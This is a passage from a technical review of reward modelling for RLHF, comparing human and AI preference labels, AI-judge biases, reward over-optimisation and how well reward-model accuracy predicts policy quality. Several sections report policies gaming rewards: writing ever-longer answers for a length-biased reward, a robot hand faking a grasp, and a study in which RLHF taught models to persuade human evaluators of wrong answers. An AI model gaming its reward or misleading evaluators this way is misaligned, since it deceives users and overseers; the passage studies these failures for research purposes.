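Lee and colleagues came closer to changing only the labels. Using Google's PaLM 2 models, they trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for each of three tasks, then trained a policy against each reward model. No reward model in the main comparison was trained on mixed labels, so it tests the AI-only model against the human-trained reference. Human raters ranked the policies' answers side by side, except on the harmlessness task, where they judged each answer separately.

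| Task | Reward models' agreement with held-out human labels (human / AI feedback) | Policies' result (human / AI feedback) | AI-feedback policy against human-feedback policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 79.3% / 74.2% | beat starting model 73% / 71% | won 50% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% / 67.8% | beat starting model 64% / 63% | won 52% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% / 69.7% | harmless answers 76% / 88% | not compared directly |

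The reward models trained on human labels agreed more often with held-out human labels on all three tasks, by as much as 8 points for helpfulness, but the human-feedback policy was not clearly better on any of them. Part of the agreement gap may arise because the human training and test labels came from the same source.

The policy trained on AI labels had a harmless rate of 88%, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. We can't tell from these rates whether the AI-feedback policy became safer or just less willing to answer, because a policy that answered every question with "I don't know" would score 100%. Bai and colleagues plotted helpfulness and harmlessness together for this reason.

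The ties on the other two tasks are less precise than they look. Raters judged about 2,000 sets of answers in total, with three raters on each. If all the sets had been used for one head-to-head comparison, the 95% interval would have been ±1.3 to ±2.2 points, depending on how correlated the three raters' votes were. The sets covered several tasks and several other policies, so the real intervals are wider.

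The comparison also changed more than the labels. For summarisation, the two reward models started from different versions of the network, because each had scored higher from its own. That is a reasonable way to tune both sides equally. The choice of final policies is more worrying. The researchers took four high-scoring versions of each policy, had a language model judge them against the starting model, and read a dozen examples themselves. The AI judge's decisions therefore influenced which policies the human raters saw, which could have given the AI-feedback policy a small advantage.

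In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers trained a summarisation reward model on the full human-labelled dataset plus AI-labelled pairs. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, and won 48% of head-to-head comparisons between the two. After length correction, these figures became 61%, 67% and 46%. None of the gaps was clearly larger than chance, but there is no sign that the AI labels helped. Because the mixture kept all the human labels, the experiment couldn't show whether AI labels can replace them. Lee and colleagues suggest trying far more AI labels than human ones, which is the case that matters for a developer with a small labelling budget.

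In another side experiment, the researchers trained two AI-feedback policies that differed only in the prompt given to the AI judge. One prompt produced labels that matched human choices on 76.1% of pairs, the other on 78.0%. Raters preferred the policy trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. That is a large effect for a 2-point difference in label quality, and the researchers caution that it rests on only two policies. The reward models' agreement scores were in the opposite order, at 77.9% for the one trained on the worse labels and 74.2% for the other.

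The main experiment also used the better prompt. The policy trained with that prompt beat the starting model 71% of the time there and 67% of the time in this experiment. This 4-point difference is twice the gap between the main experiment's two policies, so win rates from different rating sessions shouldn't be compared.

### Correcting the judge during policy training

Xia and colleagues test a setup closer to the usual mixed-label case, where a small share of the pairs have reliable labels and the rest have cheap ones. They train policies directly, without a reward model, so their results don't show how good a reward model trained on mixed labels would be.

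A numerical example illustrates their argument against simple pooling. Suppose the judge favours length so strongly that it picks the wrong answer 90% of the time when the longer one is worse. If the developer has people label a random fifth of the pairs and pools all the labels, 72% of the labels on these pairs are still wrong. The policy learns to prefer the longer, worse answer, though with less confidence. People would have to label about 44% of the pairs before the right answer got a majority. Xia and colleagues warn that pooling may even reinforce the judge's bias.

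The corrected loss, which subtracts the judge's estimated bias, works as follows. Let m be the amount by which the policy favours the answer that people prefer, as the DPO loss measures it. With the correct label, the pair's loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). With the wrong label it is log(1 + e^m), which is exactly m larger. So if the judge is wrong on a share e of pairs, then

average loss on AI labels = average loss on correct labels + e × m,

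taking m to be the same on every pair for simplicity. The extra term penalises the policy for favouring the right answer. With m = 2 and e = 0.4, the correct-label loss is 0.13 and the AI-label loss is 0.93. On the pairs that carry both human and AI labels, the gap between the two losses also averages 0.8, and subtracting it brings the loss back to 0.13.

Pairs on which the judge and the human agree add nothing to the correction, because both labels give the same loss. If the judge agrees with people on 68% of 10,000 doubly labelled pairs, the correction depends entirely on the other 3,200. Each of those pairs lowers the corrected loss in proportion to m, and this reduction never levels off as it does in the ordinary loss. A flexible enough network could keep lowering the corrected loss by raising m on those pairs, so a developer would need to watch for overfitting there.

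Xia and colleagues tested the method by having a language model compare each policy's answers with reference answers from the dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won at the lower of two temperatures. The oracle is a policy trained on the correct label for every pair. The last column shows what share of the gap between pooling and the oracle the correction closed.

| Task | Source of correct labels | Source of cheap labels | Pooled | Corrected | Oracle | Gap closed |
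|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | people | correct labels, 40% flipped at random | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | people | correct labels, 40% flipped at random | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue | a 30-billion-parameter language model | a 1.7-billion-parameter language model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The first two rows use real human annotations from public datasets, and the corrected policy comes close to the oracle. At the higher temperature, it slightly outperforms the oracle on both tasks. But the labels standing in for an AI judge's in these rows are human labels flipped at random.

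In the third row, the cheap labels came from a weak language model, so their errors probably follow a pattern. The two models disagreed on 38% of pairs, close to the 40% error rate in the random flipping test. The correction closed only 60% of the gap, and 53% at the higher temperature. The rows also differ in other ways, including which model scored the results, so the error pattern may not be the only reason for the weaker result. Still, the correction did worst on the most realistic errors, and neither kind of label in this row came from people.

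None of the experiments combine human labels with an actual AI judge's labels, and none train a policy on the small set of correct labels alone.

Xia and colleagues also apply the correction to identity preference optimisation (IPO), which doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model and directly raises the policy's chance of beating the starting model's answers. The policy writes new answers during training, and a judge estimates how often they win. The method then subtracts the judge's bias, measured on the human-labelled pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose answers the current policy is likely to write. This version made smaller gains. On summarisation at the lower temperature, it raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, with the oracle at 85.3%. An older version of IPO, whose loss has no correction term, reached 73.1%.

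### Stretching 500 human labels over 50,000 pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif use 500 human-labelled pairs to train the labeller itself. They fit a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to the language model's internal activations to predict which answer people preferred. The probe then labels 50,000 more pairs, and the policy trains on those. On Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness and harmlessness data, the probe matched 58 to 62% of the human labels. The researchers call this close to the ceiling set by label noise because annotators agree with one another about 63% of the time, but at that agreement rate the ceiling could be as high as 75%.

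Another experiment made a comparison that Xia and colleagues left out, between a policy trained directly on 500 human labels and one trained on 50,000 pairs labeled by a probe that had learned from those 500. For each of five language models, an AI judge compared the two policies' answers to 500 prompts. The probe-labeled policy clearly won for two of the models, by 47% to 29% and by 41% to 30%, and the differences for the other three could be due to chance. When the directly trained policy was given more human labels, it caught up somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500. In this experiment, the 50,000 probe labels therefore helped at most about as much as 2,000 extra human labels.

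Four human annotators compared probe-trained policies with human-trained reference policies, which used all 50,000 original labels. When both were trained with DPO, the reference won easily. With IPO, the Llama 3.2 policy trained on probe labels won 76.2% of comparisons and lost 19.0%. Taken at face value, the IPO result means that 500 human labels produced a better policy than 50,000.

The number of comparisons behind this figure is unclear. The results caption gives 250 per cell, but the text describes 250 in total across six cells. The percentages fit 16 wins, 1 tie and 4 losses out of 21, or a multiple of that, and can't come from 250 comparisons. With only 21 comparisons, 16 wins to 4 would still be unlikely if the two policies were equally good, but the true share of wins, excluding ties, could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

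The AI judge also contradicts the human votes on this policy, although the researchers say the two agree on the direction of every comparison. They use the AI judge's win+tie rates, which make the losses easy to miss.

| Probe-trained Llama 3.2 policy (3 billion parameters) | Human raters (won / lost) | AI judge (won / lost) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, against 50,000 original labels | 20.9% / 65.1% | 33.6% / 60.6% |
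| IPO, against 50,000 original labels | 76.2% / 19.0% | 34.4% / 44.8% |
| IPO, against random labels | 52.6% / 26.3% | 28.2% / 53.8% |
| IPO, against the starting model | not tested | 29.4% / 49.4% |

According to the AI judge, this IPO policy was worse than the model it started from. On another dataset, the probe-trained IPO policies lost to policies trained on random labels for all five language models. A policy trained on random labels learns very little and stays near its starting point, so these losses suggest that IPO was damaging the policies. The researchers kept most settings the same across algorithms, and those settings may not have suited IPO. If so, the comparison with the 50,000-label reference only shows which of two damaged policies was better. The DPO result is more believable because the probe-trained policies improved on the starting model, and both the human raters and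 the AI judge preferred the reference.

### When the judge labelled the training data

Human votes are expensive, so researchers usually have an AI judge compare the policies. The comparison is circular if the same judge labelled the training data, because it rewards habits the policies learned from its labels, such as writing long answers. Besides position and length bias, *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* lists family bias, in which a judge favours answers written by models from its own family.

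Suppose people would prefer the mixed-label policy on only 45% of prompts. If bias makes the judge choose that policy on 10% of prompts regardless of what people prefer, and the judge votes as people would on the rest, the policy's measured win rate is 0.9 × 45% + 10%, or 50.5%. The policy would appear to tie even though people prefer its competitor, and collecting more judge votes would not reveal the error.

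In Xia and colleagues' third experiment, the model that supplied the "human" labels also scored the final policies. This is reasonable in a simulation, because that model stands in for the people whose preferences count. But both labellers came from the Qwen family, so their mistakes may overlap more than an AI judge's and a person's would. In the first two experiments, the scoring model, GPT-4o mini, did not label any of the data, which avoids this circularity.

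Choosing a judge from a different developer reduces the problem, but many judges favour longer answers. An independent judge may also still be wrong. The AI judge that contradicted the human raters on IPO hadn't labelled any of Galatolo and Beloucif's training data. It is safer to have people vote on a random sample of the prompts and use prediction-powered inference to correct the judge's win rate. Comparing the human votes with the judge's on that sample also shows whether the judge favours one of the policies.

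### When answers mislead human raters

Human raters don't share a language model's habits to the same degree, but a policy can also learn to exploit their weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) investigates this with question answering and programming, where answers can be checked. The researchers trained one policy on an ordinary, imperfect reward and another on an ideal reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Human evaluators then judged the outputs without knowing which were right.

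Training on the ideal reward made answers correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Training on the ordinary reward raised both approval and the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right) by much more. The researchers conclude that the ordinary reward taught the model to persuade people even when it was wrong.

Some of the difference in approval has a more benign cause. In question answering, the ideal reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not encourage the policy to explain its answers well, and evaluators often marked them as "unsure". In programming, evaluators judging the ideal-reward policy became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

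Lee and colleagues may have seen a mild form of the same problem. Their human-feedback policy sometimes added plausible details that weren't in the original post, such as the author's age, where the AI-feedback policy didn't. The AI-feedback summaries were sometimes less fluent. A rater who doesn't check the post carefully will notice clumsy sentences but miss an invented age. However, when people rated 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the researchers found no significant difference between the policies.

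Human raters can be biased against the mixed-label policy, because the reference policy learned only from human choices and so has had more opportunity to learn what persuades people. To check for this, a developer can include questions with known answers and hide the answers from the raters. Suppose both policies get 60% of these questions right and raters approve every correct answer, but they also approve 30% of the reference policy's wrong answers and only 15% of the mixed-label policy's. The reference policy then gets 72% approval and the mixed-label policy 66%, and the whole 6-point lead comes from wrong answers that the raters approved.

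## Why equally accurate reward models can produce different policies

Lee and colleagues' two summarisation reward models were 5 points apart in agreement with people, yet raters couldn't tell which policy was better. A developer who has just shown that a mixed-label reward model is as accurate as its human-trained reference faces a bigger risk, which is that the two models produce different policies. Accuracy doesn't measure which answers the errors favour, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whichever answers score too high.

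### Why the highest score overstates quality

Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The mildest form, the regressional Goodhart effect, needs only some noise in the scores. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. An answer with a very high score is probably good, but it has probably also had a lucky error, so it is worse than its score suggests. If quality and error both follow normal distributions centred on zero, then

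expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

When true quality and noise have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 has a true quality of 1 on average. Optimising the score therefore raises expected quality by less than it raises the score, but never lowers it, because a higher score always means a higher expected quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) concludes that if true quality falls during training, something other than this simple kind of noise must be involved.

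The same assumptions fix the reward model's accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out numerically how accuracy relates to the share of a score gain that is real. The relationship also has a simple form:

real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)).

About 35% of a gain in score is real at 70% accuracy, 65% at 80%, and 90% at 90%. If all reward-model errors were of this kind, equally accurate reward models would always produce equally good policies.

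### Two models that both rank 75% of pairs correctly

Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers follows a standard normal distribution. The answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50 words, and length is unrelated to quality. Two reward models each score an answer as its true quality plus an error with a variance of 1. The scattered-error model adds a random amount unrelated to any feature of the answer. The length-biased model adds one point for every 50 words above the average length and subtracts one for every 50 words below it.

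Both models rank 75% of pairs correctly and do equally well under best-of-10. The highest of ten normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning answer scores about 2.18 on average. Half of that score comes from the answer's quality and half from the model's error, so both models pick answers with an average quality of 1.09, compared with 1.54 for a perfect reward model. The only visible difference is that winning answers average 200 words under the scattered-error model and 254 under the length-biased model.

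Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the starting policy already writes, so even with n = 1,000, the length-biased model's winners would average only about 315 words. Reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes. When a reward model's errors are scattered, no writing habit raises them on average, so the policy can get higher scores on new prompts only by writing better answers. Under the length-biased model, it can also get higher scores by writing longer answers, which works on every prompt and has no natural limit.

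Suppose extra length does no harm up to 400 words, and every 50 words beyond that lowers quality by half a point. A policy that drifts to 700 words gains 10 points for length and loses 3 points for quality, so its score goes up by 7 while its answers get worse. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate extremal Goodhart, where the link between score and quality in the training data no longer holds for answers unlike any in that data.

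The example is simplified, because the exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective assumes a policy that can set the probability of each answer separately. Such a policy would exploit the scattered errors too. A real policy could do some of this if it trained for a long time on few prompts and memorised answers that happened to score too high. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also limits the damage. In the exact solution, the length-biased policy's answers stay at about 250 words when τ is 1 but can reach 700 when τ is 0.05.

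A developer can look for this difference without new human labels by running both reward models over the same sampled answers and comparing the length, formatting and tone of the answers each one scores highest. But this finds only differences in features that someone thinks to check.

### Human slips and AI-judge habits

Human labeling errors are often random, while an AI judge's errors are more often systematic. If this were the only consideration, a mixed-label model would be riskier than an equally accurate human-trained one. The Bradley-Terry model also suits human errors better. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley-Terry model treats the gap between an annotator's judgment and the underlying preference as an independent random draw. It has no term for a bias that all the labels share.

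But people share biases too. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for training language models on preference labels. They found that crowdworkers and AI judges both preferred longer answers, and that policies trained on either kind of label wrote longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and choosing the best of 16 raised the average to 570. So even best-of-n can favour length heavily when the starting policy's answers vary a lot in length. Gao and colleagues also mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

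Even a completely predictable bias in an AI judge doesn't always leave a pattern in the labels. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, but the developer shuffles the order, the bias helps good and bad answers alike.

Random errors in the labels can also become systematic errors in a reward model's scores. The model learns from a limited number of pairs, and the mislabelled ones change its scores for whole kinds of answer. For example, if annotators happened to make mistakes more often on pairs where the worse answer opened with a question, the reward model would overrate such openings on every prompt, and a policy could learn to use them. Unlike a judge's bias, this error would shrink with more labels.

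### Flipped labels in a simulated crowd

Dubois and colleagues' experiments show random label errors having this effect. They wanted cheap labels that would affect training as crowdworkers' labels do, so they simulated 13 annotators with several language models and prompts, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They trained reward models on these simulated labels, on crowdworkers' labels, and on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. Then they optimised policies increasingly strongly against each reward model, using more PPO steps or a larger n in best-of-n sampling.

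Dubois and colleagues found that with crowdworkers' labels and with noisy simulated labels, the policies' win rates rose and then fell while their reward scores kept climbing. When they varied the parts of the simulation separately, this over-optimisation was strongest with both the 13 simulated annotators and the label flips, but it also seemed to appear with the flips alone. With GPT-4's consistent labels, win rates did not fall.

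That last result is weaker than it looks, because the same GPT-4 prompt that labelled the training data also judged the policies. Dubois and colleagues themselves warn that such feedback misleads developers into thinking they can safely keep optimising for much longer.

They also had crowdworkers compare four of the models with a fixed opponent, an older OpenAI model.

| Policy | Win rate with human judges |
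|---|---|
| PPO, crowdworkers' labels | 55% |
| PPO, labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model, no preference training | 44% |
| PPO, simulated crowd with flipped labels | 43% |

Training on GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that training on human labels did, and training on the noisy simulated labels produced none. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 5-point gap between human and GPT-4 labels is roughly twice its standard error. The label flips may not explain all of the 7-point gap between the two AI-labelled policies, because the simulated crowd also used other models and prompts. Dubois and colleagues did not train a policy on a mixture of human and AI labels.

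### Experiments where the true reward is known

Tracing a whole curve of rising and falling quality with human votes is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which 10% were held out for testing. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score.

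The gold score rose and then fell, under both best-of-n and PPO. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the curves fit

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α is the quality the policy initially gains per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly the gains disappear. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β), so halving β doubles that peak. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

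"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart. In the earlier example, the scattered errors would affect α and the length bias would affect β. Held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish these two kinds of error.

Several of their results bear on a developer with few human labels:

- With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. That is a warning for the small human-only model, though these were GPT-3 networks and newer ones may need fewer pairs.
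- In their main set-up the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It worked like stopping early. The researchers caution that this may depend on the training settings.
- If a developer collects fresh labels on the current policy's answers and retrains the reward model in k rounds, their formula predicts a gain of β × d × log k in the final gold score. This is a calculation under simplifying assumptions, not an experimental result, but it suggests spreading human labels over several rounds.

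Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak support for this. But their small models differed only in those two respects. All of them learned from one labeller, the gold model, whose labels were correct by definition. The experiment therefore did not test models that differ in who labelled their data, as a mixed-label model and its reference do.

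*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods, which skip the reward model, also over-optimise. With GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods' win rates well, including where they fell. Adding a length correction to the objective didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. So a developer who has corrected for length can't assume that the reward model's other errors are harmless.

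### How closely accuracy tracked policy quality

Wen and colleagues tested directly whether accuracy predicts the quality of the policy. They trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels randomly flipped for each. Every model took a turn as the true reward while the other nine played imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each, they measured the copy's accuracy against the model playing the truth, then optimised one policy against the copy and another against the truth. Policy quality was the fraction

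true-reward gain from training on the copy / true-reward gain from training on the truth itself.

The shortfall from 1 is the policy regret, or loss. Accuracy and policy quality had a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n (n = 1,280) and 0.61 under PPO. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The lower figure for PPO makes sense, because PPO moves the policy further from its starting point. Despite these correlations, copies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies.

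These correlations are uncertain. In a follow-up on the KL penalty, the same ten models gave a correlation of 0.48 under PPO with no penalty, instead of 0.61. A moderate penalty raised it to 0.67. The 90 combinations also come from only ten models, so they provide much less information than 90 independent tests.

Wen and colleagues then changed the test set to see which pairs predicted policy quality best.

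For best-of-n, the most useful pairs for testing a reward model compare a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, they compare a top answer with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further up the quality range. RewardBench's original Chat section, whose paired answers differ widely in quality, is therefore a poor guide to a long PPO run.

**Prompts.** Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with policy quality on maths, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, measuring accuracy on the same subject as policy quality didn't reliably strengthen the correlation. Replacing test prompts with paraphrases or new prompts of the same kind steadily weakened the link between accuracy and policy quality under PPO, but mattered less under best-of-n.

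**Answers per prompt.** Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO. Both gains are smaller than the variation between randomly drawn test sets. When the number of human comparisons was held fixed, extra answers per prompt helped somewhat under best-of-n but not noticeably under PPO.

Researchers also tested whether accuracy predicted over-optimisation, and found that it didn't always. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as the ground truth, true quality hardly fell even after heavy optimisation. When the model trained on 15% flipped labels served as the ground truth, true quality fell noticeably for nearly all of the copies, including some with similar accuracy.

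This set-up probably favored accuracy as a predictor of policy quality. All ten models shared a network and a dataset, the flips were random, and the range of noise levels made the better models easy to tell from the worse ones. A developer comparing a mixed-label model with its reference may see an accuracy gap of only 2 points. In a variant where the ten models learned from different amounts of data, Wen and colleagues found a much weaker correlation than when they varied the network, and they suggest this was because the models' accuracies were too similar.

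### How widely the scores spread

Two reward models can rank every answer identically and still train a policy at very different speeds. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this through reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that one policy gives to one prompt. If those answers all score nearly the same, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to push on. The researchers prove that the training time needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to

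(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result applies to an idealised version of training with exact gradients, so the paper also reports tests on real language models.

Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, and varied how many prompts came with the starting policy's own answers instead of answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with very low variance. They put all the scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by 2 would otherwise quadruple the variance.

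| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers only | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy, averaged over both kinds of answer, correlated at −0.40. A combination of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These numbers appear to rest on six models, one of them built to be accurate but to improve quality slowly, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge.

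A wide spread mostly helps by speeding up training. Over longer training, the true quality of policies trained with imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could fall. More accurate reward models generally reached a given quality with less drift from the starting policy. In another experiment, the researchers trained several language models with four public reward models. The reward model that was least accurate on RewardBench had the widest spread for every starting policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own scores but not the largest rise in true quality. The best reward model depended on the starting policy.

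In the middle rows of the table, the model trained only on the dataset's answers looks slightly better than the half-and-half model on held-out test pairs from that dataset, but it is clearly worse on answers that the policy writes. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on answers by the policy they were optimising. The two findings are compatible because Wen and colleagues trained all ten models on the same prompts and answers, so a model that did well on one source of answers probably did well on others. Razin and colleagues deliberately varied the source of the training answers. A mixed-label model is closer to the setup Razin and colleagues used if its human-labelled and AI-labelled answers come from different places.

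Random label errors shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores. If all the gaps shrink evenly, rescaling the scores fixes this, but uneven shrinkage is harder to fix. For example, a reward model might separate a strong chatbot's answers from a weak one's very well and still give nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. A developer can check for this with little compute by sampling a few answers to each prompt from the policy and comparing the variance of the two reward models' scores within each prompt, on a common scale. If the mixed-label model's variance is much lower than the human-trained model's, its policy will probably improve more slowly, and a comparison after a fixed number of steps will favour the human-trained model. These differences in variance don't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

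### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The spread of the scores still treats all errors of a given size alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which individual errors change what the policy learns. In the simplest version of their theory, reinforcement learning raises or lowers the log-odds of each answer at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

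An answer gains ground only if it scores above the policy's current average, and common answers move faster than rare ones.

Suppose that the best answer to a prompt has a true quality of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a quality of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a quality of −1. The average quality is −0.62. When the policy is trained on the true reward, the best answer's probability initially grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016 and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28, more than 17 times as fast. The policy settles on the mediocre answer. By then the average is close to 0.8, and the best answer is so rare that its probability hardly changes. Shang and colleagues prove that this stall can last arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer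 is above average, so the policy moves directly toward it.

They use this reasoning to sort errors into types.

| Error in the reward model | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy learns to give the bad answer |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually benign: the answer would lose ground anyway |
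| A wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives | Benign: the answer has almost no influence |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy avoids stalling on it |

Shang and colleagues also saw the stalling effect in a real language model, which they trained to obey two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each rule could leave the policy obeying only the easy one, while giving credit only for obeying both could teach it both.

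The guarantee behind the fourth row requires the starting probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as training continues, so the theorem guarantees little about a long run. It therefore doesn't contradict the length example, where the damage came from 700-word answers that the starting policy never wrote. The policy can also get to 700 words in steps, through 300-word answers that it does sometimes write.

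The researchers derive harm-aware accuracy from these categories. This metric counts a pair as correct if the reward model orders it correctly or scores the rejected answer below the policy's average for that prompt, which the developer estimates by sampling. Suppose the average is 2.0 and a reward model gives 1.0 to the preferred answer and 1.5 to the rejected one. The order is wrong, but training will push the policy away from both answers, so the pair counts as correct. If the rejected answer scored 2.5, the pair would count as an error.

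Shang and colleagues tested the metric with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained each language model against each reward model three times. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true quality than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less quality than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

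Even with the improvement, accuracy was a poor predictor. All the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Accuracy was much less predictive when measured on RewardBench 2 instead of the prompts used for training. These correlations are much lower than Wen and colleagues' 0.61 for PPO, although the two set-ups differ in many ways. The 13 reward models were public and came from different developers, and their errors probably differed in kind as well as number.

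Harm-aware accuracy can make a mixed-label reward model look better than it is, because it doesn't count errors on pairs where both answers score below the policy's average. It is therefore never lower than ordinary accuracy, and almost any reward model could score close to 100% if the test answers come from models much weaker than the policy. The test pairs need to include answers about as good as the policy's own. Wen and colleagues' results on the rank of the answers suggest the same for PPO.

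### What a stand-in for people leaves out

Gao, Wen, Razin, Shang and their colleagues all use a reward model in place of people. This makes thousands of measurements practical, and it works well for some purposes. Dubois and colleagues ranked training methods once with simulated labels and once with human labels and judges, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. A simulation can therefore be a good way to choose between PPO and best-of-n, even though human judges rated the policy trained on the simulation's noisy labels no better than the starting model.

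A gold reward model is much less suited to comparing human labels with AI ones, because it has one fixed set of preferences and so can't show what happens when annotators want different things. Flipping 25% of its labels at random doesn't reproduce human disagreement, because the flips affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, and people seldom disagree about obvious pairs. Wen and colleagues compared annotation budgets more realistically, using simulated annotators that erred more often on close pairs, but those errors were still independent of one another. None of these experiments includes a bias that annotators share.

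The gold model and the models trained to copy it may also make the same mistakes, since they are usually similar networks. Gao and colleagues list this as a reason their results might not carry over to real annotators. If the gold model in the earlier example also gave extra points for length, the length-biased model would look perfect and its 700-word answers would count as a success. The gold model may also score the strange answers of a heavily optimised policy wrongly, because it was trained on ordinary ones. Part of a measured rise or fall in "true" quality may therefore be the gold model's own error.

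Using a small group of human judges doesn't remove these problems. Dubois and colleagues hired 16 crowdworkers, selected because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. The win rates of 55% and 50% reflect that group's tastes on fairly simple, single-turn requests.

Finally, human labels can be wrong, whereas gold labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can over-optimise against the gap between what annotators choose and what they want, which their set-up can't capture. In their example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it. A gold reward model trained on the same feedback would probably have given that trick a high score, so a simulation built on it would have recorded no loss of quality.

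## Do reward-model scores predict how good the trained policy is

Wen and colleagues could run 90 comparisons because they used a reward model in place of people. Tests with real reward models and outside judges are much smaller, since each data point requires training and evaluating a policy. Their results also seem to conflict, with some researchers reporting a strong correlation between a reward model's score and the quality of its policy, and others reporting none or a negative one. Much of the conflict comes from which reward models each correlation included and how the researchers used the scores.

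### Nine reward models and 12,190 blind votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark and checked it against policies that people had judged. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, mostly from Arena users, and nine openly available reward models scored every answer. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the preferred one in a DPO pair. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank, using the same draw for all nine reward models. They then trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs.

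In September 2024, the researchers put the nine policies on Arena, along with three baseline Llama models that had not been trained for this purpose. Over six days, users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model wrote each answer. The table shows the resulting Arena scores and each reward model's agreement with 16,038 earlier Arena votes, excluding ties.

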